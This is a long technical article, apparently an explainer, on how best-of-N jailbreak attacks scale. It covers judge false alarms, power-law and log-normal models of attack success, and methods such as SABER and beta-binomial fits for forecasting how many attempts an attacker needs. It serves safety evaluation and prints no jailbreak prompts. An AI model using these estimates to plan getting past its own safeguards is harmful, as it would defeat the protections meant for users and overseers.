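| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would make about 63% of requests appear broken within 1,000 attempts, even if the model never fails. This figure assumes the judge is equally likely to err on every request, which is the worst case for an average rate of 0.1%. If all the false alarms fell on a tenth of the requests, at a rate of 1% each, at most 10% of requests would appear broken by mistake.

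Missed failures usually distort the curve less than false alarms do. A judge that misses half of all failures at random has the same effect as halving p, so the curve needs about twice as many attempts to reach a given height. On a logarithmic axis, that is a modest shift to the right. False alarms push the curve towards 100% even if the model never fails. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to choosing a judge for a best-of-N test. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports false-alarm rates separately because they directly inflate the measured attack success rate.

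Showing in advance that a judge is good enough for a long test is impractical. To keep false alarms from marking more than 1% of requests as broken when each request gets 10,000 attempts, the false-alarm rate f may have to be as low as one in a million. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate would require the judge to grade about three million answers known to be harmless without a single false alarm.

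The October 2026 test in which Nguyen and colleagues repeated 50 unchanged requests, at temperature 0.8, shows how far judges can diverge on real answers. Besides the refusal-phrase check and the stricter judge model, they used a fine-tuned classifier, whose result fell between the other two:

| Judge | ASR@1 | ASR@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Check for the absence of refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0% | 80% |
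| Qwen3-30B, scoring how specific and convincing the answer is | 0% | 50% |
| Informal manual review | not reported | about 42% |

The classifier's 80% is not strictly comparable with the other figures, because the classifier judged only one answer per request, which another scoring model had picked. When Qwen3-30B counted a request as broken, the manual review usually agreed.

Trying each request only once would have revealed little about the refusal-phrase check's errors. Suppose the model never truly failed on 25 of the 50 requests. If the check wrongly flagged about 3.5% of harmless answers, it would have an even chance of flagging all 25 requests at least once within 100 attempts each. At the same rate, it would have about a one-in-six chance of flagging none of 50 harmless answers, one per request.

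False-alarm rates also vary between attacks. In the same study, an attack that translated requests into less widely spoken languages had a success rate across three models of 96.0% when judged by the refusal-phrase check and 2.7% when judged by Qwen3-30B. The researchers read the 50 final answers from Vicuna-7B and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. A tester who had measured the check's errors on ordinary refusals would not have expected these false alarms.

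*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with 6,642 human labels and found that best-of-N attacks were especially prone to false alarms. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people agreed were harmful. This correction is crude because it treats every broken request as if only one of its answers had been flagged. The researchers also labelled only answers that one judge had already flagged, so the finding that judges do little better than a coin flip applies to these doubtful cases, not to plain refusals.

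*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) is more reassuring. Its judge's precision was only 59% in one group of answers and 54% in another. But false alarms often affected repeated sampling less than single attempts, because most successful runs contained several answers flagged as harmful, and only one had to be truly harmful for the run to count as a success.

The two results are compatible because the effect of false alarms depends on how f compares with p. If f is 0.1%, a request with a p of 1% produces about ten real failures for each false alarm, while a request with a p of 0.01% produces about ten false alarms for each real failure. False alarms therefore distort the curve most at its right-hand end, where the requests still unbroken have a very small p.

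One possible remedy, proposed in *The Great Pretender*, is to ask the judge about each answer several times and count a success only if every verdict is "harmful". If a judge flags a borderline answer 30% of the time, requiring three harmful verdicts in a row reduces the chance of counting it as a success to under 3%. The method does not help when the judge makes the same mistake every time. Using several different judges may not help either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found some requests on which the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

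Human review is more reliable, and testers can save time by focusing on the requests with the fewest flagged answers. If a judge flagged 40 of a request's 100 answers, a reviewer can read a sample of those 40 and reduce k in proportion to the false alarms found. If the judge flagged only one or two, the reviewer should read every flagged answer, because a single false alarm could cause an unbroken request to be counted as broken.

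## Why average success looks like a power law

If each attempt at a single request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N. This chance shrinks by the same factor with every further attempt, which is exponential decay and much steeper than the power law that Hughes and colleagues fitted. Under a power law, the share of requests still unbroken shrinks by a fixed factor each time N grows tenfold.

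After 100 attempts per request, the attack had still failed on 59% of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If every request had the same probability p of being broken on each attempt, p would be about 0.53%, and the attack would still have failed on only 0.5% of the requests after 1,000 attempts. Hughes and colleagues found that it had still failed on 37% of them.

Schaeffer and colleagues raised this puzzle in February 2025, in a paper they published later that year at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They answer that the requests differ in p, and that an average of many exponential curves need not be exponential.

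### Mixing easy and hard requests

Take a request with p = 0.5. It withstands N attempts with probability 2^(−N). Now take a large set of requests whose values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their average p is also 0.5, so the two cases look the same after one attempt. But the unbroken share of the mixed set is the average of (1 − p)^N over all values of p:

∫ (1 − p)^N dp, from 0 to 1, = 1/(N + 1)

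| Attempts | One request, p = 0.5: chance of being unbroken | p spread evenly: unbroken share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |
| 100 | about 1 in 10^30 | 1 in 101 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 10^301 | 1 in 1,001 |

The second column falls exponentially as N grows. The third falls as a power law with an exponent of 1 once N is large, since making ten times as many attempts leaves a tenth as many requests on which no attempt has succeeded.

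Each request's p stays the same throughout the attack, but the easy requests break early, so those left are mostly requests with a small p. In the mixed set, a request that has withstood N attempts has a 1/(N + 2) chance of breaking on the next one, which is 1% after 98 refusals. For the request with p = 0.5, the chance is 50% however many refusals came before.

A request is likely to survive N attempts only if its p is below roughly 1/N. In the evenly spread set, about 1/N of the requests have a p that small, so about 1/N of the set survives. The same reasoning works for other spreads. Suppose half the requests in a set have a p of 10%, a quarter have 1%, an eighth have 0.1%, and so on, with each group half the size of the one before and its p a tenth as large. The unbroken share is then 65% after 10 attempts, 33% after 100, 16% after 1,000 and 8% after 10,000. It halves with every tenfold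 increase in attempts, which is a power law with an exponent of 0.30, close to the 0.28 calculated earlier for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### The theorem

Schaeffer and colleagues turned this reasoning into a theorem that holds in both directions. The theorem is about the density of p, which describes how concentrated the requests are around each value of p.

- If the density near zero behaves like C × p^(b − 1), for positive constants b and C, then −log(ASR@N) approaches C × Γ(b) × N^(−b) as N grows.
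- If −log(ASR@N) approaches A × N^(−b), then, under mild conditions, the density near zero must behave like (A/Γ(b)) × p^(b − 1).

Γ is the gamma function, whose value is fixed for any given b. The evenly spread set has b = 1, a flat density and Γ(1) = 1, which gives N^(−1) as before.

The first half follows from an approximation for large N, when only requests with a small p remain unbroken. For small p, the probability of remaining unbroken, (1 − p)^N, is almost e^(−Np), so the unbroken share is close to the integral of C × p^(b − 1) × e^(−Np). Substituting u = Np turns this into C × N^(−b) times the integral of u^(b − 1) × e^(−u), which is Γ(b). The unbroken share is therefore close to C × Γ(b) × N^(−b). When ASR is close to 1, −log(ASR) almost equals the unbroken share, so the same result holds for it.

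The exponent b therefore measures how densely the requests cluster near p = 0. When b is below 1, the density rises without limit as p approaches zero, and the curve falls slowly. With b = 0.28, for example, lowering a small threshold tenfold only about halves the share of requests with p below it. When b is above 1, very hard requests are rare and the curve falls quickly. The easy requests don't affect the exponent, so an even spread of p from 0 to 0.1 gives the same b as an even spread from 0 to 1.

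Some spreads of p give no power law. In one case that Schaeffer and colleagues worked out, no request has a p below a positive minimum, p_min, and the curve falls as (1 − p_min)^N / N, an exponential multiplied by a power of N.

The theorem describes what happens as N grows without limit. A test that stops at 10,000 attempts can say very little about requests with a p far below 1 in 10,000, so a straight line over the tested range does not establish that the density keeps the form p^(b − 1) all the way to zero. (Some forecasting methods estimate this density first and calculate the curve from it, and software reliability researchers apply the same mathematics to faults with different rates.)

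### The data on individual requests

To check the explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues plotted a curve for each of the 159 requests in Hughes and colleagues' data, and for each of 128 mathematics problems that Brown and colleagues had given repeatedly to Pythia, a family of small language models. In both sets, −log of the success rate fell exponentially for each item, while the average over items fell as a power law for nearly every model.

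The mathematics problems are better evidence for the exponential part because the jailbreaking program stopped at the first success, and a single success can't show the shape of a request's curve.

The estimated values of p clustered near zero in the way the theorem requires. A Kumaraswamy distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, fitted them well once the researchers added a parameter for the largest p, which was often only about 1% or 10%. The exponents implied by these distributions agreed with the slopes of the success curves, though less closely for the harmful requests than for the mathematics problems. This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem because both numbers come from the same attempts and the averaging formula links them.

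The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose curve was unusually steep. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the attack succeeded on every request within the attempts allowed, so there were no very hard requests to slow the curve's fall. False alarms from the judge may also have contributed. Hughes and colleagues, who removed false alarms by hand, report a final ASR of 94% for a model that they call Llama 3 8B in one place and Llama 3.1 8B in another. If this is the same model, the attack failed on about one request in 17, and false alarms partly caused the steep fall.

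### Where the spread in difficulty comes from

The mathematics doesn't explain why p varies so much between requests. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that people who build test sets deliberately include items of varied difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to write about a curve when it forms a striking pattern. If the first conjecture is right, b depends on the choice of requests as well as on the model, and two developers who use different test sets can't compare their exponents.

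Much of the difficulty does seem to depend on the request. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by the number of attempts each took to break, with unbroken requests tied for last, and compared the rankings between models to get the rank correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 mentioned earlier. Those correlations are close to the highest one could expect, because the attempt on which a request first breaks is a very noisy guide to its p. If first successes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10,000, two runs against the same model would correlate at only about 0.77.

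A version of Llama 3 8B with a defence called circuit breaking correlated less with the other models, at only 0.3 to 0.5, which suggests that the defence protects against a somewhat different set of requests. The correlations between the logarithms of the attempt counts were also lower than the rank correlations, so the order of difficulty is largely the same across models, but how much harder one request is than another varies more.

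Subject matter explains part of the spread. When Biroli tested 200 HarmBench requests on a small open model, the typical p ranged from about 2% to about 7% across six subject categories. But most of the variation was within categories, and the differences between categories were no longer significant under stricter judging.

Safety training also widens the spread. Biroli compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after the training that turned it into a chatbot. The training lowered the typical p from about 49% to about 1.2%. It also raised the typical variation between requests from a factor of about 1.4 to almost 6, so some requests became far harder to break than others.

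### A floor under p

Two papers from 2026 disagree about what happens at the right-hand end of the curve. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) compared plain repeated sampling with sampling after an attack has added crafted text to the request. They generated this text with two automated methods, GCG and AutoDAN, and used Mistral-7B to judge the answers. The main experiments covered Llama and OLMo chatbots, with requests from HarmBench and from AdvBench, another public collection. According to the abstract, the main trends held for models of 3 to 70 billion parameters.

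With no added text, or with a weak attack, they found the familiar power law. With a strong attack, they found an additional exponential factor:

- Weak or no attack: unbroken share ≈ C × N^(−b)
- Strong attack: unbroken share ≈ C × N^(−b) × e^(−μN)

On logarithmic axes, the first formula is a straight line and the second bends downward. The curve for a model labelled "GPT-Turbo 4.5" stayed roughly straight even under attack, while Llama 3.2 3B's bent sharply.

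Halder and colleagues explain the bend by arguing that a strong attack raises p to at least some minimum, p_min, even for the safest requests. Without the added text, some requests have a p arbitrarily close to zero. With it, each request's probability of a safe answer is at most 1 − p_min, and so equals 1 − p_min multiplied by some fraction. The chance that all N answers are safe is then (1 − p_min)^N multiplied by that fraction to the power N. The first factor is the same for every request and gives the exponential, with μ = −ln(1 − p_min), which is close to p_min when p_min is small. Averaging the second factor over the requests gives a power law if the requests cluster near p_min as they clustered near zero in the earlier theorem. When μ = 0, the result reduces to that theorem.

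The floor has little effect until N approaches 1/p_min. If p_min is 0.1%, the exponential factor reduces the unbroken share by 10% at 100 attempts, 63% at 1,000, and more than 99.99% at 10,000.

They also built a simplified model of text generation, based on the physics of spin glasses (disordered magnets with many stable states), to show how a floor could arise. Possible answers fall into clusters, some labelled unsafe, and the attack text acts like a magnetic field that pulls the output towards the unsafe ones. A weak field leaves some requests almost perfectly safe, which produces a power law, while a strong field gives every request some chance of an unsafe answer, which produces the exponential factor. The model shows that their assumptions are consistent with each other, but it has only two possible tokens and is not evidence that real language models have such a floor.

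### An exponent that drifts

In September 2026, Biroli argued that the success curve is not a true power law even before the bend, and that the bend may come from the test set. Besides the runs with many answers per augmentation described earlier, he made 10,000 attempts at each of the same 400 AdvBench requests on two models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each attempt used a fresh augmentation and drew one answer, and the program continued after the first failure. The augmentations were mostly random noise added to the numbers that represent the request inside the model. Adding this noise requires access to the model's weights. A smaller test with random letter changes gave the same general pattern.

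His theory treats an unsafe answer as the crossing of a barrier. One part of the barrier's height depends on the request and the other on the augmentation, and the chance of crossing falls exponentially with the height. For augmentation a at temperature T:

p_a = e^(−α − η_a/T), up to a maximum of 1

Here α is fixed for each request and η_a is drawn at random for each augmentation. Biroli found some support for this picture inside the 3-billion-parameter model, where a direction in the internal activity predicted how risky an augmentation was. Shifting the noise by one standard deviation to lower the predicted barrier raised the failure rate from 5.6% to 16.4%, and the opposite shift lowered it to 2.2%.

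With one answer per augmentation, the success curve depends only on p averaged over augmentations. Biroli assumes that α follows a bell curve across requests and makes a similar assumption about the typical size of η. The logarithm of p then approximately follows a bell curve too, so p is approximately log-normal. The density of a log-normal distribution near zero falls off faster than any power of p, so by the theorem of Schaeffer and colleagues, the success curve can't settle into a power law. Feng and colleagues instead assume a beta distribution, which does give a fixed exponent.

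Biroli's curve has a local exponent, the slope at a particular N, which keeps growing. If m is the median p and σ is the standard deviation of ln p, the local exponent is approximately:

W/σ² + W / (2(1 + W)²), where W is the solution of W × e^W = σ² × N × m

For extremely large N, this grows like ln(N × m)/σ². These are the values he measured for Qwen2.5-7B with two judges, Granite Guardian and HarmBench's classifier:

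| Attempts | Measured, Granite Guardian | Measured, HarmBench classifier | Biroli's fit to the HarmBench labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The formula fits the HarmBench labels well but the Granite Guardian labels less closely. With the median and spread fitted to the Granite Guardian labels, it gives an exponent of about 1.2 at 3,000 attempts, well above the measured 0.89. The exponent rises throughout, but a log-normal may not be exactly the right shape either.

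Part of the disagreement with Hughes and colleagues arises because Biroli's exponents describe the unbroken share, while theirs describe −log(ASR). The two quantities differ while ASR is low. In the earlier Gemini 1.5 Flash results, the exponent of the unbroken share rises from 0.15 between 100 and 1,000 attempts to 0.20 between 1,000 and 10,000, while the exponent of −log(ASR) is 0.29 in both ranges. Even when p is evenly spread, the exponent of the unbroken share is N/(N + 1), which rises at first and then settles at 1.

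The choice of measure does not explain all of the drift. If we convert the Granite Guardian figures to −log(ASR), using the unbroken shares that Biroli's fit implies, the exponent still rises from about 0.55 at 30 attempts to 0.90 at 3,000. Hughes and colleagues might have seen more drift without their shuffling, which makes the end of the curve look too shallow. They did notice a slight downward bend for GPT-4o.

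### The last request in the set

Biroli's explanation for the exponential part needs no floor. A test set has a finite number of requests, P, and one of them has the smallest p. Once N passes 1/p for that request, nearly all the others have broken and the expected unbroken share is approximately:

(1 − p_min)^N / P

This is a pure exponential, and it would appear even if a larger set contained much harder requests. On Qwen2.5-3B, with Granite Guardian as the judge, each of the 400 requests failed at least 90 times in 10,000 attempts. The smallest p was therefore about 0.9%, and the hardest request should dominate the curve somewhere after 111 attempts. The measured curve followed the log-normal prediction up to about that point and then diverged from it, with its local exponent rising from about 2 to about 100.

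Biroli then drew random subsets of the 400 requests and plotted a curve for each. The bend came later in larger subsets, as his explanation predicts.

In his own audit, people read 97 of the answers that only Granite Guardian had flagged on the 20 hardest requests and found just two harmful. So the smallest p in this example was mostly the judge's false-alarm rate, about 1.4% on those requests. With HarmBench's classifier as the judge, five requests never produced a failure in 10,000 attempts, and the curve had no such bend. False alarms can therefore give the apparent p a minimum that the model's true p does not have.

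Biroli did not test GCG or AutoDAN text, and he says his theory does not cover attacks that improve a request step by step. He has shown that a finite test set can produce an exponential bend, but not that it caused the bend Halder and colleagues found.

They report bends under strong attacks and on weak models, but both explanations predict this pattern, so it can't show which is right. A stronger attack raises p for all requests, so it exhausts a finite set sooner. When Biroli doubled the strength of his noise on 100 requests, the typical p rose from about 0.1% to about 5% and the spread between requests narrowed. Under his fitted distributions, that would move the bend from around 36,000 attempts to around 65, even without a floor.

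### Enlarging the set of requests

A better test is to add more requests of the same kind and see whether the bend moves. If there is a floor, the bend stays near 1/p_min however many requests there are. If the bend comes from the hardest request in the set, it moves to the right, because a larger set will usually include a harder request. The distance depends on the distribution of p. The table shows roughly where the bend would begin, taking the smallest p to be the value that one request in P falls below:

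| Distribution of p | 400 requests | 4,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Floor at 1%, with many requests close to it | 100 | 100 |
| Log-normal, as fitted to Qwen2.5-3B | 100 | 150 |
| Log-normal, as fitted to Qwen2.5-7B | 11,000 | 37,000 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 400 | 4,000 |

A model like Qwen2.5-3B is a poor choice for this test, since ten times as many requests would barely move the bend. A model with a wide spread of p gives a clearer result but needs tens of thousands of attempts per request. The new requests must also differ in substance from the old ones, because rewordings would tend to have similar values of p and add little to the hard end of the set.

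Testers who can't add more requests can compare subsets of the ones they have, as Biroli did. Doing this with Halder and colleagues' data would be the most direct check on their floor. If the curves for 50, 100 and 200 requests all bent at the same N, the finite number of requests could not be causing the bend.

The result affects what we can conclude about requests outside the test. If there is a true floor, other requests of the same kind would also break at the exponential rate. If the bend comes only from the hardest request in the set, it gives no information about harder requests that the set lacks, and the unbroken share of new requests would keep falling at the slower rate seen before the bend.

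Testing more requests can't show whether a floor on the success rate per attempt comes from the model or from the judge. If the judge flags at least 1% of harmless answers on every request, the curve will still bend near 100 attempts, however many requests are tested. To rule this out, people have to read the flagged answers to the hardest requests.

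## Forecasting success beyond the attempts tested

A tester who has made 100 attempts at each request may want to know what an attacker would achieve with 10,000. The log doesn't show this directly, because the result depends mostly on requests that have not failed yet. Every forecasting method extrapolates from an assumed shape for the success curve or for the distribution of p behind it.

We can check the methods on an invented test set where we know the right answer. Suppose p follows a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1). The number α sets how densely the requests cluster near p = 0, and β sets how quickly they thin out towards p = 1. Feng and colleagues used α = 0.4 and β = 4 in their simulations. These values give an average p of α/(α + β), or 9%, which is also the ASR at one attempt. The ASR rises to 41% at 10 attempts, 74% at 100, 89% at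 1,000 and 96% at 10,000.

With 159 such requests and 100 attempts at each, a tester would expect about 42 requests to show no failures. Some of the 42 might have a p of 1 in 200 and others 1 in 20,000. The tester can infer the mix only from the pattern of failures in the other 117.

The crudest forecast substitutes k/n for p in each request, giving 1 − (1 − k/n)^N. A request with no failures is predicted never to break, while a request with one failure in 100 attempts is predicted to break almost certainly within 1,000. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is therefore the same 74% already seen at 100, which is more than 15 points too low.

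### Extending a straight line

The tester can next try the power law that Hughes and colleagues fitted to their curves, −log(ASR@N) = aN^(−b). The tester plots −log(ASR@N) against N on logarithmic axes, fits a straight line and extends it to larger N. In the invented set, a line through the values at 10 and 100 attempts gives 90.1% at 1,000 and 96.5% at 10,000, both within one percentage point of the true values.

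Hughes and colleagues fitted the line to 1,000 attempts and forecast the final ASR. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for written requests, with 10,000 attempts. With 7,200 attempts, it was 6.3 points for pictures and 2.5 for audio. The average over everything was 4.6 points. The line was more accurate than a forecast of no change after 1,000 attempts, which would have missed by about 15 points on average for the six models whose written results appeared earlier.

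The forecasts were consistently too low for models with a high final ASR. This may be partly because shuffling the log raises the curve everywhere except at its right-hand end, which makes the fitted line too shallow. In the invented set, shuffling the first 1,000 attempts would raise the value at 100 attempts from 74% to 81%. A line through the values at 100 and 1,000 would then forecast 94.2% at 10,000 instead of 96.0%. In an appendix, Hughes and colleagues tried a modified resampling method to reduce the problem.

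A line can also forecast too much success. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that a power law usually holds only at large N, and that a small test may cover a steeper part of the curve. Suppose the unbroken share is 0.9/N + 0.1/N^0.2. The first term dominates at small N and the second at large N. A line through the unbroken shares at 1 and 10 attempts forecasts that 0.4% of requests will withstand 1,000 attempts, but the true figure is 2.6%. Ordinary regression also gives every point on the curve equal weight, although some are much more precise than others.

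### Fitting the distribution of p

Schaeffer and colleagues proposed estimating the distribution of p first and calculating the curve from it. A request that produces no failures in n attempts has an estimated p of zero, which the usual distributions can't accommodate, though its true p may only be too small for n attempts to reveal. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore sort the requests into bins by estimated p, with the lowest bin running from 0 to 1/n, and choose the distribution that best reproduces the number of requests in each bin.

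To test the method, they generated artificial data with a known exponent b and gave each method only part of it. The new method's relative error in b was about a tenth of the line's. For the same accuracy, it needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation. They showed this large gain only for b on artificial data. On real data, they had only the rough agreement between exponents mentioned earlier.

Kazdan and colleagues, several of whom also wrote that paper, later found that the bins bias the result. They simulated 10,000 problems with p spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 100 attempts at each. The binned method put too many problems near zero, which makes forecasts of success too low.

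Their replacement works directly with the counts. If p follows a beta distribution, the probability of k failures in n attempts is:

C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

Here B is the beta function, B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). The tester multiplies these probabilities over all requests and uses a program to find the α and β that maximize the product. Statisticians call this a beta-binomial fit. The formula handles zero failures like any other count, so the method needs no bins.

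The number of attempts can also differ between requests, even when it depends on earlier results. For example, a tester who made 100 attempts at every request and then continued with those that no attempt had broken can use the whole log without a correction. The other two methods can't use such a log as easily.

This freedom lets the tester concentrate attempts on the requests that most affect the forecast. Kazdan and colleagues give each new attempt to whichever of the hardest requests has had the fewest so far. To support this choice, they derive the best allocation for a simpler estimator. That allocation gives each request attempts in proportion to √(p(1 − p)^(2N − 1)). The expression is largest at p = 1/(2N), so a forecast for 1,000 attempts depends most on requests that fail about once in 2,000 attempts, and hardly at all on whether an easy request has a p of 25% or 75%.

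They compared the methods on real data, using 10,000 attempts per problem as the ground truth. The beta-binomial fit did at least as well as the others for every model, number of attempts and budget they tried.

### SABER and its errors

In early 2026, Feng and colleagues applied the same beta-binomial fit to jailbreaks, in a method they call SABER. For large N, a beta distribution gives:

unbroken share ≈ Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × N^(−α)

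In the invented set this is 1.69 × N^(−0.4), so each tenfold increase in attempts leaves about 40% of the unbroken requests still standing. The formula can serve as a forecast as it is, but Feng and colleagues usually did better by starting from the unbroken share already measured at n attempts:

unbroken share at N ≈ unbroken share at n × (n/N)^α

They call this the anchored estimator. It no longer needs β, and it corrects for some of the mismatch between the real distribution and a beta. In the invented set, 26.4% of requests withstand 100 attempts. Multiplying that share by 10^(−0.4) gives a forecast that 10.5% will withstand 1,000 attempts. The forecast ASR is therefore 89.5%, and the true value is 89.4%.

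For the test on real models, they made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests for all twelve combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. They then drew 100 attempts per request at random, forecast ASR@1,000 from these and compared it with the value from the full data. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for their baseline. These figures appear in the abstract and match the twelve individual results. The introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66, and a later passage gives 1.8 and 9.4 for what appears to be the same setting.

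The 12.04 makes the improvement look larger than it is, because the baseline is the crude k/n forecast, which in effect assumes that no more requests will break. Feng and colleagues found that the anchored estimator also beat a straight-line forecast, which is a fairer baseline, but their headline reduction of 86% is relative to the k/n forecast.

Errors in percentage points also shrink automatically as ASR approaches 100%. For one attack on GPT-4.1 mini, the forecast was 99.71% and the measured value was 99.97%. The error was 0.26 points, but the forecast unbroken share, 0.29%, was about ten times the measured 0.03%. The largest error in points was for random letter changes on the same model, with a forecast of 82.5% and a measured value of 88.6%.

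Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was exact. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts tend to be low and leave the cause to future work. Statistical checks showed no clear conflict with a beta distribution in nine of the twelve combinations. The other three had borderline results or unusually many requests with a p near 0 or 1.

SABER's confidence interval allows for error in α but treats the measured ASR@100 as exact. In the invented set, with 159 requests and 100 attempts at each, the standard error of α is about 0.05, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 87 to 92% at 1,000 attempts and 94 to 97% at 10,000. If the tester is generalizing to other requests of the same kind, ASR@100 also has a standard error of about 3.5 points. A bootstrap over requests covers both sources of error, though it still assumes that the beta shape is right.

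The formula also runs backwards, to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a target ASR:

N = n × (unbroken share at n / (1 − target))^(1/α)

In the invented set, reaching 95% takes about 6,400 attempts by this formula. An estimated α of 0.45 instead of 0.4 would give about 4,000, and 0.35 would give about 11,600, so small errors in α matter much more here than in a forecast of ASR. By the formula, risk grows slowly with N when α is small, although Feng and colleagues write that it grows rapidly. They report three tests with 200 attempts per request and a target of 95%. The forecasts were 197, 382 and 466 attempts, and the true values were 223, 320 and 484. None of these forecasts went far beyond the 200 attempts already made.

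They also studied how to divide a fixed number of attempts among requests. With 10,000 attempts on requests like those in the invented set, the estimate of α is most precise with about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 requests. This split works well if p follows a beta distribution. But ten attempts are too few to distinguish a p of 1 in 1,000 from a p of 1 in 100,000, so the estimates for hard requests depend on the assumed shape of the distribution.

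### How a log-normal tail changes the forecast

Biroli argues that p is closer to log-normal, which means fewer extremely hard requests than a beta distribution implies. To see what is at stake, take a second invented set in which p is log-normal, capped at 1, with a median of about 3%. Its spread is chosen so that both sets have the same ASR at 10 and 100 attempts:

| Attempts | Beta, α = 0.4 and β = 4 | Log-normal |
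|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 16% |
| 10 | 41% | 41% |
| 100 | 74% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 99% |

After 10,000 attempts, 4.2% of requests in the first set remain unbroken, about six times the 0.7% in the second. An attacker would need about 6,600 attempts per request to reach 95% success in the first set and about 1,300 in the second. The sets also differ at one attempt, because the second has more very easy requests. That difference would not help a tester work out which tail of hard requests a set has, since a distribution with many easy requests can have any number of hard ones.

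Biroli compared the two assumptions on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. He fitted each to a grid with up to 100 augmentations per request, then forecast the share of requests still unbroken at up to 10,000. Beyond the fitted range, forecasts from his own assumption were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2, while those from the beta distribution were wrong by a factor of about 1.7 on the smaller model and 1.9 on the larger. His assumption still gave more accurate forecasts when he used stricter judges, and when he fitted half of the requests and forecast the other half.

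However, Biroli's fit used 30,000 answers per request, three times the 10,000 attempts he was forecasting. His results are good evidence about the shape of the tail on two small models, but they don't establish that a tester with 100 answers per request could forecast as well.

A log-normal tail would explain why most of SABER's forecasts were too low, but so would other things, including false alarms from the judge. A tester can check the shape on their own data by fitting both distributions to the first 100 attempts and comparing the forecasts with the results recorded over 1,000 attempts. If neither is clearly better, publishing both forecasts is more honest than choosing one.

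### The worst of many different queries

The estimates so far are for an attacker who repeats one request. A developer with millions of users needs a different estimate, because most queries arrive once and no two are quite alike. The two estimates differ even when the requests come from the same set. In the first invented set, ten attempts at one randomly chosen request produce at least one failure 41% of the time, while one attempt at each of ten randomly chosen requests produces at least one failure 61% of the time. The second figure is higher because a very hard request uses up only one of the ten attempts.

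Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, asked how dangerous the worst query becomes as the number of different queries grows. They call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, which is p for a fixed wording without augmentations. Their forecast depends on the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, whereas the right-hand end of the curve in a best-of-N forecast depends on the hardest requests, which have the lowest p.

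They first convert each elicitation probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, says that the largest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. Under it, the share S of queries with a score above ψ falls exponentially at the high end:

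log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Setting S = 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds. When that score is converted back to a probability p, −log p is a power law in n.

Suppose that the top query in 100 produces the behaviour once in a million answers, and the top query in 1,000 does so once in about 32,000. −log p falls by a quarter between the two. If it falls by a quarter again with each tenfold increase in queries, the top query in 10,000 will produce the behaviour about once in 2,400 answers, and the top query in 100,000 about once in 340. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would probably not have produced the behaviour at all.

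For the main test, Jones and colleagues used a language model to generate 100,000 queries for each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemical or biological information. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they calculated from the model's token probabilities without drawing samples. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

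The Gumbel forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, was wrong by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. Since 72% of the Gumbel forecasts came within a factor of ten, the rest must include some very large misses. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the Gumbel method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

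They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when every query gets a single answer. Their forecasts from 1,000 queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method. This chance can be high even if no query has a high elicitation probability. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a failure, there will be at least one failure 63% of the time.

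The probability of one exact answer is only a proxy for the probability of a harmful answer, because a model can give the same information in many wordings. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers drew 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked for a telling keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Another test used 100,000 sets of standing instructions and multiple-choice questions about behaviour such as seeking power. The average error in the highest probability was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

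### What makes forecasts fail

A forecast for large N may depend on very few requests. In the first invented set, about 8 of the 159 requests have a p below 1 in 10,000. A different draw of 159 could easily contain 4 or 12, and 100 attempts at each would hardly reveal the difference. If no request fails, the beta-binomial fit has no best values of α and β, and the tester can report only an upper bound on p. Someone with access to the model's token probabilities can sometimes calculate values of p far below 1/n, as Jones and colleagues did.

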